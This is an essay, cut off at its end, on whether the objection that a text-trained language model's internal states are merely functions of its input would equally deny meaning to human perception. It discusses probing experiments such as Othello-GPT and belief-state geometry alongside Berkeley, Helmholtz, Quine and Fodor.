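# Whether the input-function objection would equally deny meaning to human perception

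## The objection and the reply to it

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Many of these models have learned only from text, without pictures, sound or a body. Researchers have still found internal states in them that match the situation a text describes, such as which of several beakers is empty after a round of pouring, or which squares of a game board hold black discs. People who accept these results disagree about whether the findings have anything to do with meaning.

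According to the input-function objection, a state recovered from a text-trained model is no evidence of meaning because it is only a function of the input sequence. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from experience, make the parity reply that a person's picture of the world is also a function of an input history. An input history is everything a system has received so far, whether text or sensory signals. If dependence on the input rules out meaning, it rules it out for people as well. Empiricists therefore charge that the objection overgenerates, because the same reasoning leads to a conclusion that its own proponents reject.

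### Form and meaning

The objection grows out of a distinction between the form of language and its meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) defined form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They wrote this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to a communicative intent i that e can evoke. Understanding means retrieving i given e. A second relation, C, links each expression to its conventional meaning, which stays constant across all contexts of use. A conventional meaning must have an interpretation, such as a way to test it for truth against a model of the world, so C also connects language to something outside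 it.

Training on text prediction supplies many examples of e and none of i, so a system trained only on form has, a priori, no way to learn either relation. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more form. Bender and Koller ask the reader to imagine a model that has seen all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but no compiler and no record of what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to execute a program. They admit that the test is unfair, and their point is that the training data lack what it requires. They concede that a learner could in principle get at the meaning of Java from the unit tests in the GitHub code, which list the output a program should give for a certain input. They add that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognize unit tests, though they assert this more than they argue for it.

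Their best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns from statistical patterns to predict one speaker's answers, then cuts the line and answers in that speaker's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when the other speaker sends detailed instructions for a coconut catapult, it can even get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks the other speaker, who begs to know how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

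Researchers call the missing connection grounding, which is whatever ties symbols or internal states to things beyond other symbols. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still describes the view that text-only models lack grounding as the most commonly accepted one, but notes that opponents now point to what researchers have found inside the models. Bender and Koller had considered this defence. They accepted that a network's internal representations capture similarity between words, but called this a weak reflection of actual meaning. They also argued that these representations lack interpretations and so can't be conventional meanings. They wrote before the two experiments that have since shaped the debate.

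### Reading a state out of a network

While a network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To find out what information the activations carry, an experimenter uses a probe, which is a separate and much smaller program. The experimenter runs the network on many inputs that describe known situations, records the activations, and trains the probe to predict the situation from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the situation.

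That leaves room for two mistakes. First, the probe might work out the information itself instead of finding it in the network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a probe that reads a list of game moves from a network's activations and works out the board using rules it learned in its own training. Experimenters guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by running the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison. Second, the activations might contain the information without the network ever using it. To test for this, experimenters alter the activations to match a different situation, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output fits the altered situation.

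Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did both with text in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, which they presented as an empirical response to Bender and Koller. They took BART and T5, two language models that had learned from ordinary text, and trained them further on two kinds of very simple story. In Alchemy, people had written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in a row of beakers. In TextWorld, a program generated text adventures with rooms, keys and chests. The most informative facts are those the text implies but does not state. For example, after "You pick up the key", the chest that held the key is empty, although the sentence does not mention the chest.

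A linear probe on T5 got every fact right for 96.9% of the entities in TextWorld and 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy. The Alchemy figure is less impressive given that guessing every beaker still holds its starting contents scores 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained network scores 64.9%. T5's advantage over the untrained network is clearer when every fact about every entity in a situation must be right. The probe on T5 achieved this for 14.3% of situations in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld, compared with 0.4% and 11.3% for the untrained network.

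For the intervention, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two versions of one Alchemy story, one in which the first beaker is emptied and one in which the second is. They then spliced the second story's encoding of the second beaker into the activations for the first story. The resulting activations matched no text the model had processed and implied that both beakers were empty. With the splice, 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two stories without it. As the researchers stress, these are error-prone representations of tiny worlds, but the splice changed the output in the predicted direction.

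The second experiment used the board game Othello instead of English. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of the squares played. It received no rules, no board and no information about which squares are adjacent. After 20 million randomly generated legal games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory of past games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the experimenters removed from the training data every game that begins with one particular opening move, a quarter of the game tree.

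Linear probes did badly on Othello-GPT, with an error that never fell below 20%. A two-layer probe read the state of each square (black, white or empty) with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The experimenters then changed one square of the network's internal board in each of 2,000 test cases and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Half of the edited boards could not arise in a legal game. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per case on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, while its predictions from before the edit, scored against the same edited boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59. The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence because no list of legal moves leads to them, so the network can hardly have recalled the right answers from similar lists.

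In 2025 a replication put seven language models through the Othello test. In some settings it matched the models' internal features to the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without any examples that paired the two. Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, added pictures of the board to the move lists and found that both performance and the robustness of the internal representations improved. So move lists are enough for a usable board, though apparently not for the best one. There is also a caveat about Othello-GPT itself. Three of its makers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report that closer study turned up a variety of brittle heuristics at work in the network alongside its world model. (A world model consists of internal states that stand for how things are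 and that a system uses to predict or act.)

### From tokens to senses

The observation behind the input-function objection already appears in both papers. Li, Nye and Andreas point out that the Alchemy text gives the starting contents of every beaker, so one can in principle compute the later contents from the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe the Othello board as a function of the input tokens (the units the network takes in, here moves) and note that writing a program to compute it is straightforward.

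The objection starts from the fact that a trained network turns a sequence of tokens into activations by fixed arithmetic, so the same sequence always gives the same activations. It holds that any state a probe finds in those activations is the sequence rearranged, and that because the sequence was form, the rearranged version is form too. On this view, finding a board inside the network gives no reason to think that anything in the network is about a board.

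This wording is a reconstruction from the form and meaning argument, not a quotation from a critic. Bender and Koller argue about what a system can learn from its training data. They object that neural representations lack interpretations, not that they depend on the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise a related concern, warning that if the input data already contain a model of the world in simple form, finding one in the network shows nothing about what the network has computed. They question whether the network deserves credit for the computation and draw no conclusion about meaning.

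The parity reply applies the objection to perception by replacing tokens with sensory signals. What a person thinks is in a room depends on the signals that have reached their eyes, ears and skin, now and in the past. By the objection's reasoning, the person's picture of the room is just those signals rearranged, and gives no reason to think that anything in the person is about a room. Few people who raise the objection against language models will accept that conclusion. So the inference from "function of the input" to "no evidence of meaning" must be faulty, or at least depend on an unstated premise. Even if the reply succeeds completely, it only removes an argument against meaning in language models and doesn't supply an argument for it.

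The closest published argument to this reply answers a different objection. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots" that merely reproduce statistical patterns. They say the charge overgeneralizes, because human cognition also involves a good deal of pattern recognition, and nobody concludes from this that people lack understanding. Their answer need not carry over to the input-function objection, which concerns what a system's states depend on rather than how the system works and learns. The philosopher David Chalmers comes close to the same idea in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He sets out the argument that thought requires senses and that language models have none, and notes that a defender of the models could count their text input as a sort of sense.

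Defenders of the objection can respond by naming something that perception has and text lacks. One candidate is a causal connection to things in the world, of the kind that on some theories determines what a system's states are about. Cats cause a person's perceptions of cats, whereas a text-trained model gets only what people have written about cats. Another candidate is action, since a perceiver can move, touch and ask, and so can test which states of the world its signals indicate. The most demanding answer is embodiment, the view that representing the world requires a body with senses, movement and needs. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) suggests that this view would gain support if models with added images and video still fell short of human comprehension. All of these responses concede that perception depends on signals,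 but they deny that a state must therefore be about the signal at the system's boundary, since it could be about the thing in the world behind that signal.

### Content, reference and understanding

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether an internal state has content, meaning that it is about something and could be correct or incorrect. For example, if a state in Othello-GPT has the content that square E6 is black, the state is wrong when E6 is white. The second is whether words refer, such as whether "cat" in a model's output refers to cats. The third is whether the system understands.

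Whether a speaker's words have meaning and whether the speaker has beliefs and desires are separate questions. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who knows no French and pronounces French sentences from a phonetic script. Whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them is open to debate, but the person has beliefs and desires either way. Arguments about reference often depend on claims about content, however. According to *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, models trained on text have no information about the things that words refer to, so they cannot form the intention to refer, and without such intentions their outputs have no meaning. Probing results bear directly on the claim that models lack this information, because it is a claim about their internal states.

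Understanding is harder to define, and writers on the same experiment handle it very differently. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* compares Othello-GPT to a crow that has built up a representation of a game from what it hears, and declines to comment on whether the crow understands. *Does AI Understand the World* treats the same network as a compelling demonstration of world models, and concludes from such models that language models do, to some extent, understand the world. A probe's error rate cannot support that conclusion without a theory of understanding, and the essay itself says that no agreed scientific test for understanding exists. The input-function objection and the parity reply are mainly about content and reference, so understanding matters to them only if someone argues that content or reference requires it.

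## What "a function of the input" does and does not imply

Written out premise by premise, the input-function objection is short:

1. The state that a probe recovers from a text-trained model is a function of the text.
2. Whatever is a function of form is itself only form.
3. Form alone has no meaning, so the recovered state has no meaning.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise, so the dispute is over the second. We can call the second the inheritance premise, because it implies that a state inherits its status from whatever went into it.

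In mathematics, a state is a function of a text if the same text always gives the same state. A memory cell that always holds the number 7 meets this very weak condition. So does the number of vowels in the text, which is not itself language. A researcher who knows that a state is a function of the text knows how the state can vary, but not what it is about, if anything.

Bender and Koller's own definitions supply a counterexample to the inheritance premise. They define conventional meaning as constant across contexts, so if an expression has only one conventional meaning, that meaning is a function of the expression. By the premise, the meaning would then be only form, which contradicts their distinction between form and meaning. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who never state the premise, but a defender has to repair it. The obvious repair is to say that whatever a system computes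 from form alone is only form. The defender can then grant that English words have particular meanings but say that a system with only the words cannot work out which. The parity reply has to address this repaired premise.

### The parity reply and the ways out of it

The parity reply has steps of its own:

1. A person's model of the world is a function of that person's sensory history.
2. Sensory signals have no more meaning in themselves than text has.
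3. Some states in a person's model of the world do have meaning.
4. So a system can compute meaningful states from signals that have no meaning in themselves, and the inheritance premise, stated generally, is false.

An impulse in the optic nerve is a brief change in voltage, much like an impulse from the ear, and nothing in the impulse itself marks it as a signal of a cat.

The counterexample applies only if the premise is stated generally. An objector can insist that the premise covers only form, which in Bender and Koller's sense excludes nerve impulses. But that restriction is arbitrary unless the objector can explain why computing on words never yields meaning while computing on voltages sometimes does, and a definition of form doesn't explain this.

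An objector could look for a relevant difference between text and perception, or deny, as some philosophers do, that human perception is a function of sensory signals at all. An objector could also accept that human states have no meaning either. That position is consistent, but it gives no reason to think less of models than of people.

*On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) argues that people have no "direct" access to the world either, and that most human knowledge rests on earlier knowledge. A chemist can rely on a published measurement without having stood in the laboratory. Centuries of writing and experiment have tied texts closely to the world, so a learner can gain knowledge from them without meeting the things they describe. This makes the difference between having and lacking contact with the world seem smaller. But an objector can reply that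 the chemist has seen other laboratories, and that someone had to make the measurement.

Gomes and Shyam add that rebutting a slogan against language models implies nothing positive about what the models can do. The parity reply has the same limit, because some functions of form are only form. Spelling a sentence backwards, for example, just produces more letters. The reply leaves open whether the states inside a language model are like the backwards sentence or like a person's picture of a room.

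Goldstein and Levinstein direct their overgeneralization charge at a related argument, the "stochastic parrots" objection that language models are trained only to predict the next word. Besides human cognition, they cite computer-vision models, which also learn from patterns and which many people think represent features of the world. They think the question is what abilities a system develops through training on patterns. They add that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words, much as knowing some physics would help predict the text of a physics textbook.

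The input-function objection covers systems that the parrot argument does not. Suppose an engineer wrote by hand a program that read stories and tracked who was in which room. It would have no training objective, so the parrot argument would not apply. But its states would still be functions of text, so the input-function objection would apply in full.

### A door, an eye and a witness

A small calculation shows what perception and reading have in common. A Bayesian filter is a rule for computing a belief from the signals received so far. It starts from a prior, which is the probability of each possibility before any signal arrives. For each new signal it multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely that signal would be if the possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. (If the thing in question can change between signals, the filter also allows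 for the change.)

Suppose a door is equally likely to be open or closed, and an observer receives signals reading "open" or "closed". Each signal is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. An "open" signal is four times as likely when the door is open as when it is closed (0.8 / 0.2 = 4), so it multiplies the odds that the door is open by four. A "closed" signal divides those odds by four.

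The odds start at 1 to 1. One "open" signal raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A second raises them to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If a "closed" signal follows, the odds drop back to 4 to 1. The order of the signals makes no difference, because multiplying by four twice and dividing by four once gives the same result in any sequence.

This calculation does not depend on what the signals are made of. They could be glimpses of the door through fog, or written reports from a witness who is right four times out of five. Either way, the belief after two "open" signals is 0.94, and it is a function of the signals.

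The example rests on two assumptions that may not hold for real signals. The first is that the signals are independent. If the second report copies the first, it adds nothing and the belief should stay at 0.80. Written sources often copy each other, and glances can fail in the same way if the observer looks twice through the same distorting pane. The second assumption is that the observer already knows which signal goes with which state of the door. Learning this from the signals alone would be much harder.

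### What computation can and cannot add

There is a sound idea in the input-function objection, and information theory states it exactly. The mutual information between two things, written I(W; X), is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W, measured in bits. Let W be the state of the world, X the signals and Z any state that a system computes from them. If the world affects Z only by way of X, then

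I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X).

This is the data-processing inequality. No amount of computation on the signals can produce more information about the world than the signals already carried.

For the door, the uncertainty before any signal is exactly one bit. After one signal, the observer gives 0.8 to one possibility and 0.2 to the other, which leaves an uncertainty of

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

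One signal therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the door. Two signals carry about 0.46 bits, less than twice as much, because the second partly repeats the information in the first.

A language model cannot get more information about a door from written reports than the reports contain, just as a brain cannot get more from the impulses its eyes send than those impulses contain. The inequality sets an upper limit, which is above zero in both cases. To use it to rule out meaning, an objector would have to show that text carries no information about the world, but reports from a witness who is right 80% of the time do carry some.

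A state can be a function of the input and still retain only selected information from it. After two signals there are four possible sequences but only three possible beliefs, because "open, closed" and "closed, open" both lead back to 0.50. The filter discards the order of the signals but keeps all 0.46 bits of information they carry about the door.

The X in the inequality has to include every route by which the world affects the system. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain the word "Paris", but a model can supply it because training on other texts shaped its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Comparing the model's state with the prompt alone would wrongly credit the computation with information that came from training.

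Carrying information is not enough for meaning, and philosophers disagree about how much information a state needs to carry to represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two standards. Under the strict one, which they attribute to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that the door is open only if the probability that the door is open, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability. Both the glimpse and the witness's report carry the information that the door is open under the looser standard, and neither does under the strict one. Neither standard favours seeing over reading when the two are equally reliable.

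### Two versions of the objection

"It is only a function of the input" can mean two things, and much of the argument depends on which one the speaker intends.

In the estimate version, the model's estimate of how things are is a function of the input. This is true of every finite learner, since a person, a thermostat or a network can only use what has reached it, what was built into it and perhaps some random noise.

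In the fixed-world version, the input determines the state of the world itself. Board games and the simple stories about beakers are like this. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello and the moves played so far can work out the entire board.

In the door example, unlike in Othello, the input does not determine the state of the world. A closed door produces two "open" signals 4% of the time and an open door does so 64% of the time, so when two "open" signals arrive, the door is closed one time in seventeen. An observer can therefore correctly calculate that the door is probably open when it is in fact closed. In Othello, a player who knows all the moves and still gets the board wrong has made an error in the computation.

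The parity reply succeeds against the estimate version of the objection, unless the objector adopts one of the available responses. Human estimates depend on input just as a model's do, so this dependence can't be what deprives the model of meaning.

Perception is not a counterexample to the fixed-world version of the objection, because perceptual signals do not determine what is out there. An objector can consistently say that a state in Othello-GPT is a compressed list of moves, with nothing further for it to be about, while a perceptual state is about something beyond the signals.

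This consistency limits the fixed-world version to games and self-contained stories. A newspaper archive doesn't determine who fired first in a battle, because reports arrive late, contradict one another and are sometimes false. A model that learns from ordinary text is in the same position as the observer at the door, so the fixed-world version doesn't apply to it. Othello-GPT has become the standard example in this debate partly because its board is so easy to check, but that also makes it one of the cases least like perception.

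The argument is weaker than it looks even within games. A blindfolded chess player hears the moves called out. The moves determine the position, and the player's mental picture of the board is a function of them, yet few people would deny that the player is thinking about the position. An objector may answer that the player has seen chessboards before. That may well be relevant, but it is a fact about the player's history and has nothing to do with the moves determining the position. The fixed-world case also does better by Dretske's strict standard, because a state that tracks the Othello board without error meets that standard and no belief about the door ever does.

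### Belief states inside transformers

If the fixed-world version does not apply to ordinary text, the interesting experiments are those where the input leaves the world uncertain. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that Bender and Koller started, compares meaning to a latent variable, a hidden factor behind a set of data. The essay objects that the argument "Meaning is not there, therefore it cannot be learned" would seem to rule out learning any latent variable, yet learning systems recover latent variables all the time. Its example is the hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. A learner can often work out the hidden structure from the tokens. The essay concedes that the learner has a large advantage in this example, because the learner starts out knowing that the data came from such a process.

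Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, put transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in roughly this situation. They trained small transformers to predict tokens from hidden Markov models, and then looked inside for the beliefs that a Bayesian filter would compute. The filter's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. If η is the current list and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities for emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another, the new list is

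η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the door calculation with movement added.

One of their illustrations is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, over and over. An observer knows this cycle but not where in the cycle the process is. After seeing 0 then 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next. After seeing 1 then 0, the observer knows only that the process is equally likely to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. The next digit is a fifty-fifty guess in both situations, but the digit after it is certain to be 0 only in the first. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next digit would lose that information.

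The filter's possible beliefs about one process with three hidden states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the filter's belief, and the same fractal appeared, emerging gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs so they no longer matched the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, which is good evidence that the fitting procedure had not created the pattern.

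A second process emitted two random bits and then a third bit computed from them. Here 36 beliefs are possible, and many give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's internal states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only loosely matched distances between next-bit odds (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction.

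These systems were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs can be read from the networks, but they say they did not test whether the networks carry out Bayesian updating. Later work has addressed some of these limitations.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network uses such beliefs. They trained transformers on sequences from two interacting processes, then overwrote the network's belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence. The edit moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to those a Bayesian filter would make from the new belief. The method did not work on every process they tried.

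Large language models do something similar with processes that first appear in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the filter's beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Injecting a different belief moved the language models' predictions towards it, while injecting a random one did not. However, the researchers had picked processes that the language models could predict well, and could not rule out that the edits worked by changing the odds for the next token rather than the fuller belief.

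In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in readable English rather than in strings of letters. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally shifting the active direction to a neighbour on a ring. He then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text alone. The text does not determine the hidden variable. Even an ideal observer who fully knew the writing model and the ring identified the active direction only 76% of the time. A probe on the small transformer was correct 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for blind guessing. A second transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped at random, reached 52% on the same documents, so much of the first one's success came from recognizing the traces of each direction rather than from knowing how the directions follow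 one another.

For ordinary text with nothing planted in it, the evidence is thin. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged like a belief over several possibilities. Of 13 candidates, 5 passed at least one version of the main test, which required position within the whole arrangement to predict the next word better than any single feature did. Levinson calls the result preliminary, and the paper is inconsistent about whether one of three random comparison groups also passed.

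Every belief in these experiments is a function of the tokens, as an objector can say. The 0.94 credence of someone looking at a door through fog is likewise a function of their input. But at least in the experiments with hidden processes, the tokens do not settle everything a belief can be right or wrong about.

### What the input leaves out

The estimate depends on the prior as well as the input. Suppose the door is open only 10% of the time. The odds that it is open start at 1 to 9, and two "open" signals multiply them by 16, which gives a probability of 16/25, or 0.64. Another observer who receives the same signals but starts with even odds reaches 0.94, so the belief is a function of the signals only once the prior is fixed.

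In people, part of the prior comes from evolution, which has shaped the infant nervous system over millions of years. A language model's prior comes from its architecture and training. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that nearly every learning system has a prior, explicit or not, and that a very general one, such as the assumption that texts tend to follow the order of events, might be enough to get a learner started on meaning.

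Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, show how a transformer's architecture affects its internal states. A Bayesian filter processes signals one at a time, multiplying at each step, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier tokens, processes them in parallel. In the small transformers they studied, the state just after attention was close to the prior plus a separate correction for each earlier token. In the door example, that sum would be 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 after two "open" signals, which is too large to be a probability. A later stage of the network reshapes the sums, and the final state closely matches the filter's beliefs. Someone who knew only the tokens could have predicted the final state, but predicting the intermediate one also requires knowing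 how the network is built.

This is awkward for the repaired inheritance premise, which concerns whatever a system computes from form alone, because strictly speaking no system computes anything from its input alone. An objector can respond that the priors have different origins, since evolution shaped the human prior among real predators and cliffs, while a text-trained model got most of its prior from other text. If that difference matters, it is because of how each prior came about. Once the prior is in place, both systems' estimates are still functions of their input.

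## Whether human perception is a function of sensory signals

The parity reply depends on the claim that what a person takes the world to be like is a function of the signals that have reached their senses, given whatever evolution built in. Many philosophers and scientists have held something close to this, though several added conditions that support the objector's position more than the empiricist's. Others reject the claim.

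The parity reply requires only that beliefs about how things stand in the world depend on sensory signals. This is narrower than the old doctrine, held by Aquinas, that nothing is in the intellect that was not previously in the senses. Chalmers argues against views of this kind in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, where he imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and still judges that one plus one is two. The parity reply is compatible with pure thinkers, because they would have no idea how things stand in the world, such as whether a door is open.

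### Sight as a language

The comparison between perceiving and reading is about three centuries old. In *An Essay towards a new Theory of Vision* (1709), Berkeley argued that what people see relates to what they would feel by touch as words relate to their meanings. He called sight a "universal language of the Author of Nature" (God) that teaches people how to get what their bodies need and avoid what would harm them. Its signs do not resemble what they signify, but people understand them because they have learned from experience which sights go with which sensations of touch. A man blind from birth, told by his guide that he will reach a precipice after so many steps, would think this close to prophecy, though sighted people make such predictions all day and no longer notice.

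Berkeley argued that a visible square is a fitter sign of a felt square than a visible circle is only because it has four distinct parts to mark the four sides. He was answering the objection that the visible square can't be an arbitrary sign, since it seems far more like the felt square than the circle does. He compared the case to spelling. The written word "adultery" has eight letters for what he counted as eight distinct sounds, yet nobody thinks it resembles the spoken word. It is arbitrary that letters stand for sounds at all, but once people have settled that, the choice of letters for each word is no longer arbitrary. People overlook this in the case of sight because its signs are the same everywhere and nobody remembers learning them.

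If a sight need not resemble what it signifies, as Berkeley held, then the word "cat" can have meaning even though it looks nothing like a cat. This helps the parity reply by removing one supposed difference between text and perception. But Berkeley also held that sights signify because the perceiver has repeatedly seen and touched things together, which helps the objector. A text-trained model has no second channel to pair with its words, which is close to Bender and Koller's complaint about training data. An empiricist can correctly answer that touch only delivers more signals, so the pairing joins signals to signals. Still, joining two kinds of signal might achieve something that one kind alone cannot.

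The Irish scholar William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight when first able to see. Berkeley predicted from his theory that they could not, because they would not yet have learned the language of vision.

Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested whether five patients in India could match shapes by touch and sight just after surgery restored their vision. The patients were aged 8 to 17 and had been blind from birth or soon after. They examined a shape resembling a toy building block and then picked it out from a pair. They chose correctly 98% of the time when they used touch for both steps, and 92% when they used sight for both. When they felt the first shape and had to pick it out by sight, they scored 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The patients whom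 the researchers retested later had improved a great deal, some within days.

The 92% rules out the simplest explanation, that the patients could barely see the shapes, but not every explanation of that kind. John Schwenkler pointed out in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects* (2012) that someone could match two sights by their outlines or flat features without yet seeing either as a solid shape. In that case, the patients had more to learn than which sights go with which feelings. Either way, they had to learn something before they could use the new signals to pick out shapes they already knew. But they learned while looking at things and handling them at the same time, and a model trained on text can do neither.

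### Signs and their causes

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz reached a similar view from the study of nerves. In *The Facts in Perception*, a lecture he gave in Berlin in 1878, he said that the kind of sensation depends entirely on which nerve responds. Pressure on the eyeball, or an electric current through the eye, produces a sensation of light even in the dark. The same vibrations produce a sensation of light when they strike the eye and warmth when they strike the skin. Even within a single sense, different causes can produce the same sensation. Red light mixed with greenish blue looks the same white as yellow light mixed with ultramarine.

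Helmholtz concluded that a sensation is a sign of its cause, not an image of it. (The wording "signs, not images" comes from another English version of the lecture, *The Facts of Perception*.) An image has to share something with its object, as a statue shares the shape of the person. A sign only has to recur whenever the same object acts on the senses in the same circumstances. He granted that this sounds like very little but insisted that it is enough for science. Suppose a certain berry develops red pigment and sugar as it ripens. Redness and sweetness then occur together in people's sensations of it. How red looks and how sugar tastes depend on the human body, but the link between the pigment and the sugar is a fact about the berry.

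Helmholtz conceded that the qualities of sensation reveal nothing about what things are like in themselves, but he thought sensations preserve the patterns in which events recur and follow one another. An empiricist can point out that text preserves patterns too, including his example of berries that become red and sweet as they ripen. The objector can reply that Helmholtz never defined a sign by its pattern alone. He called sensations effects that external causes produce in our organs, so a sign must also have the right sort of cause. He also thought that perceivers learn about space largely through their own movements.

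Experiments on ferrets bear on whether anything in the brain labels a signal as light or sound in advance. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) operated on newborn ferrets so that, on one side of the brain, fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ear to the cortex. Once the animals had grown, the experimenters trained them to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound, showing the lights where the intact side of the brain would process them. Then they flashed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect, and the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. The ferrets could also tell gratings of different fineness apart through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal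 one.

In the rewired ferrets, tissue that ordinarily handles sound came to handle light, apparently because it received signals from the eye. This supports the parity reply's premise that sensory signals have no more meaning in themselves than text has. It is weaker evidence on whether a brain could make sense of any stream of signals. The input still came from an eye, with neighbouring points in the scene mostly sending signals to neighbouring places, and the ferrets had moved about and bumped into things since birth. Nobody has raised an animal on only a passive stream of symbols, which would be a closer comparison to language models.

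### Everything a person has to go on

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1969) wrote in *Epistemology Naturalized* that the stimulation of people's sensory receptors is "all the evidence anybody has had to go on" in forming a theory of the world. Earlier empiricists had tried to derive the truths of science from sensory experience, or at least to translate scientific statements into statements about experience. Quine thought that both projects had failed, and proposed that philosophers study how people actually get from sensory stimulation to a theory of the world. A person receives certain patterns of light and in time produces a description of a three-dimensional world and its history. Quine called the input meager and the output torrential.

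In a later essay, *Things and Their Place in Theories*, Quine (1981) says that our notion of things is an apparatus that helps us foresee how our receptors will be triggered from how they were triggered before. If we replace the triggerings with tokens, we get roughly the task a language model is trained on, plus the hypothesis that a notion of things would help with it. Quine did not mean this sceptically. He held that people, sticks and stones are as certain as anything gets, and that nerve endings are external things too, which we know about through the same science. So in his view, a person's whole picture of the world can depend on stimulation and still be about sticks and stones.

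Up to this point, Quine gives the empiricist the strongest support. But he thought that two principles of empiricism had survived. The second, which favors Bender and Koller, is that learning what words mean must ultimately rest on sensory evidence. A child learns its first words in the presence of things that stimulate both the child and the speaker. A linguist studying an unknown language without help from related ones starts the same way, by noting what people say and what is happening around them. Both begin with what Quine called observation sentences, on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. He wrote that these sentences "afford the only entry to a language."

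A model trained only on text did not begin learning language that way. If Quine is right about how anyone learns a language, the model's problem is the kind of input it gets, not its dependence on input, which Quine attributes to everyone.

### Processes that respond only to form

In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), the philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the claim from the evidence to mental processes. He assumed that thinking consists of computations on mental representations. He concluded that mental processes respond only to the form of representations, roughly their shape or syntax, and not to what the representations refer to or whether they are true. He called this the formality condition.

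Fodor asks the reader to picture the mind as a computer that reads and writes on a tape. The senses are "oracles" that also write on the tape, and the physical energies that strike them determine what they write. Once the marks are on the tape, only their form affects the computation. It would go on in exactly the same way if a demon with a typewriter had produced the same marks to deceive the machine. A decade earlier, Terry Winograd had built something similar, a program that simulated moving blocks and answered questions in English about what it was doing. Winograd had arranged the program's memory as it would have been if the blocks existed, so Fodor called the machine "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot."

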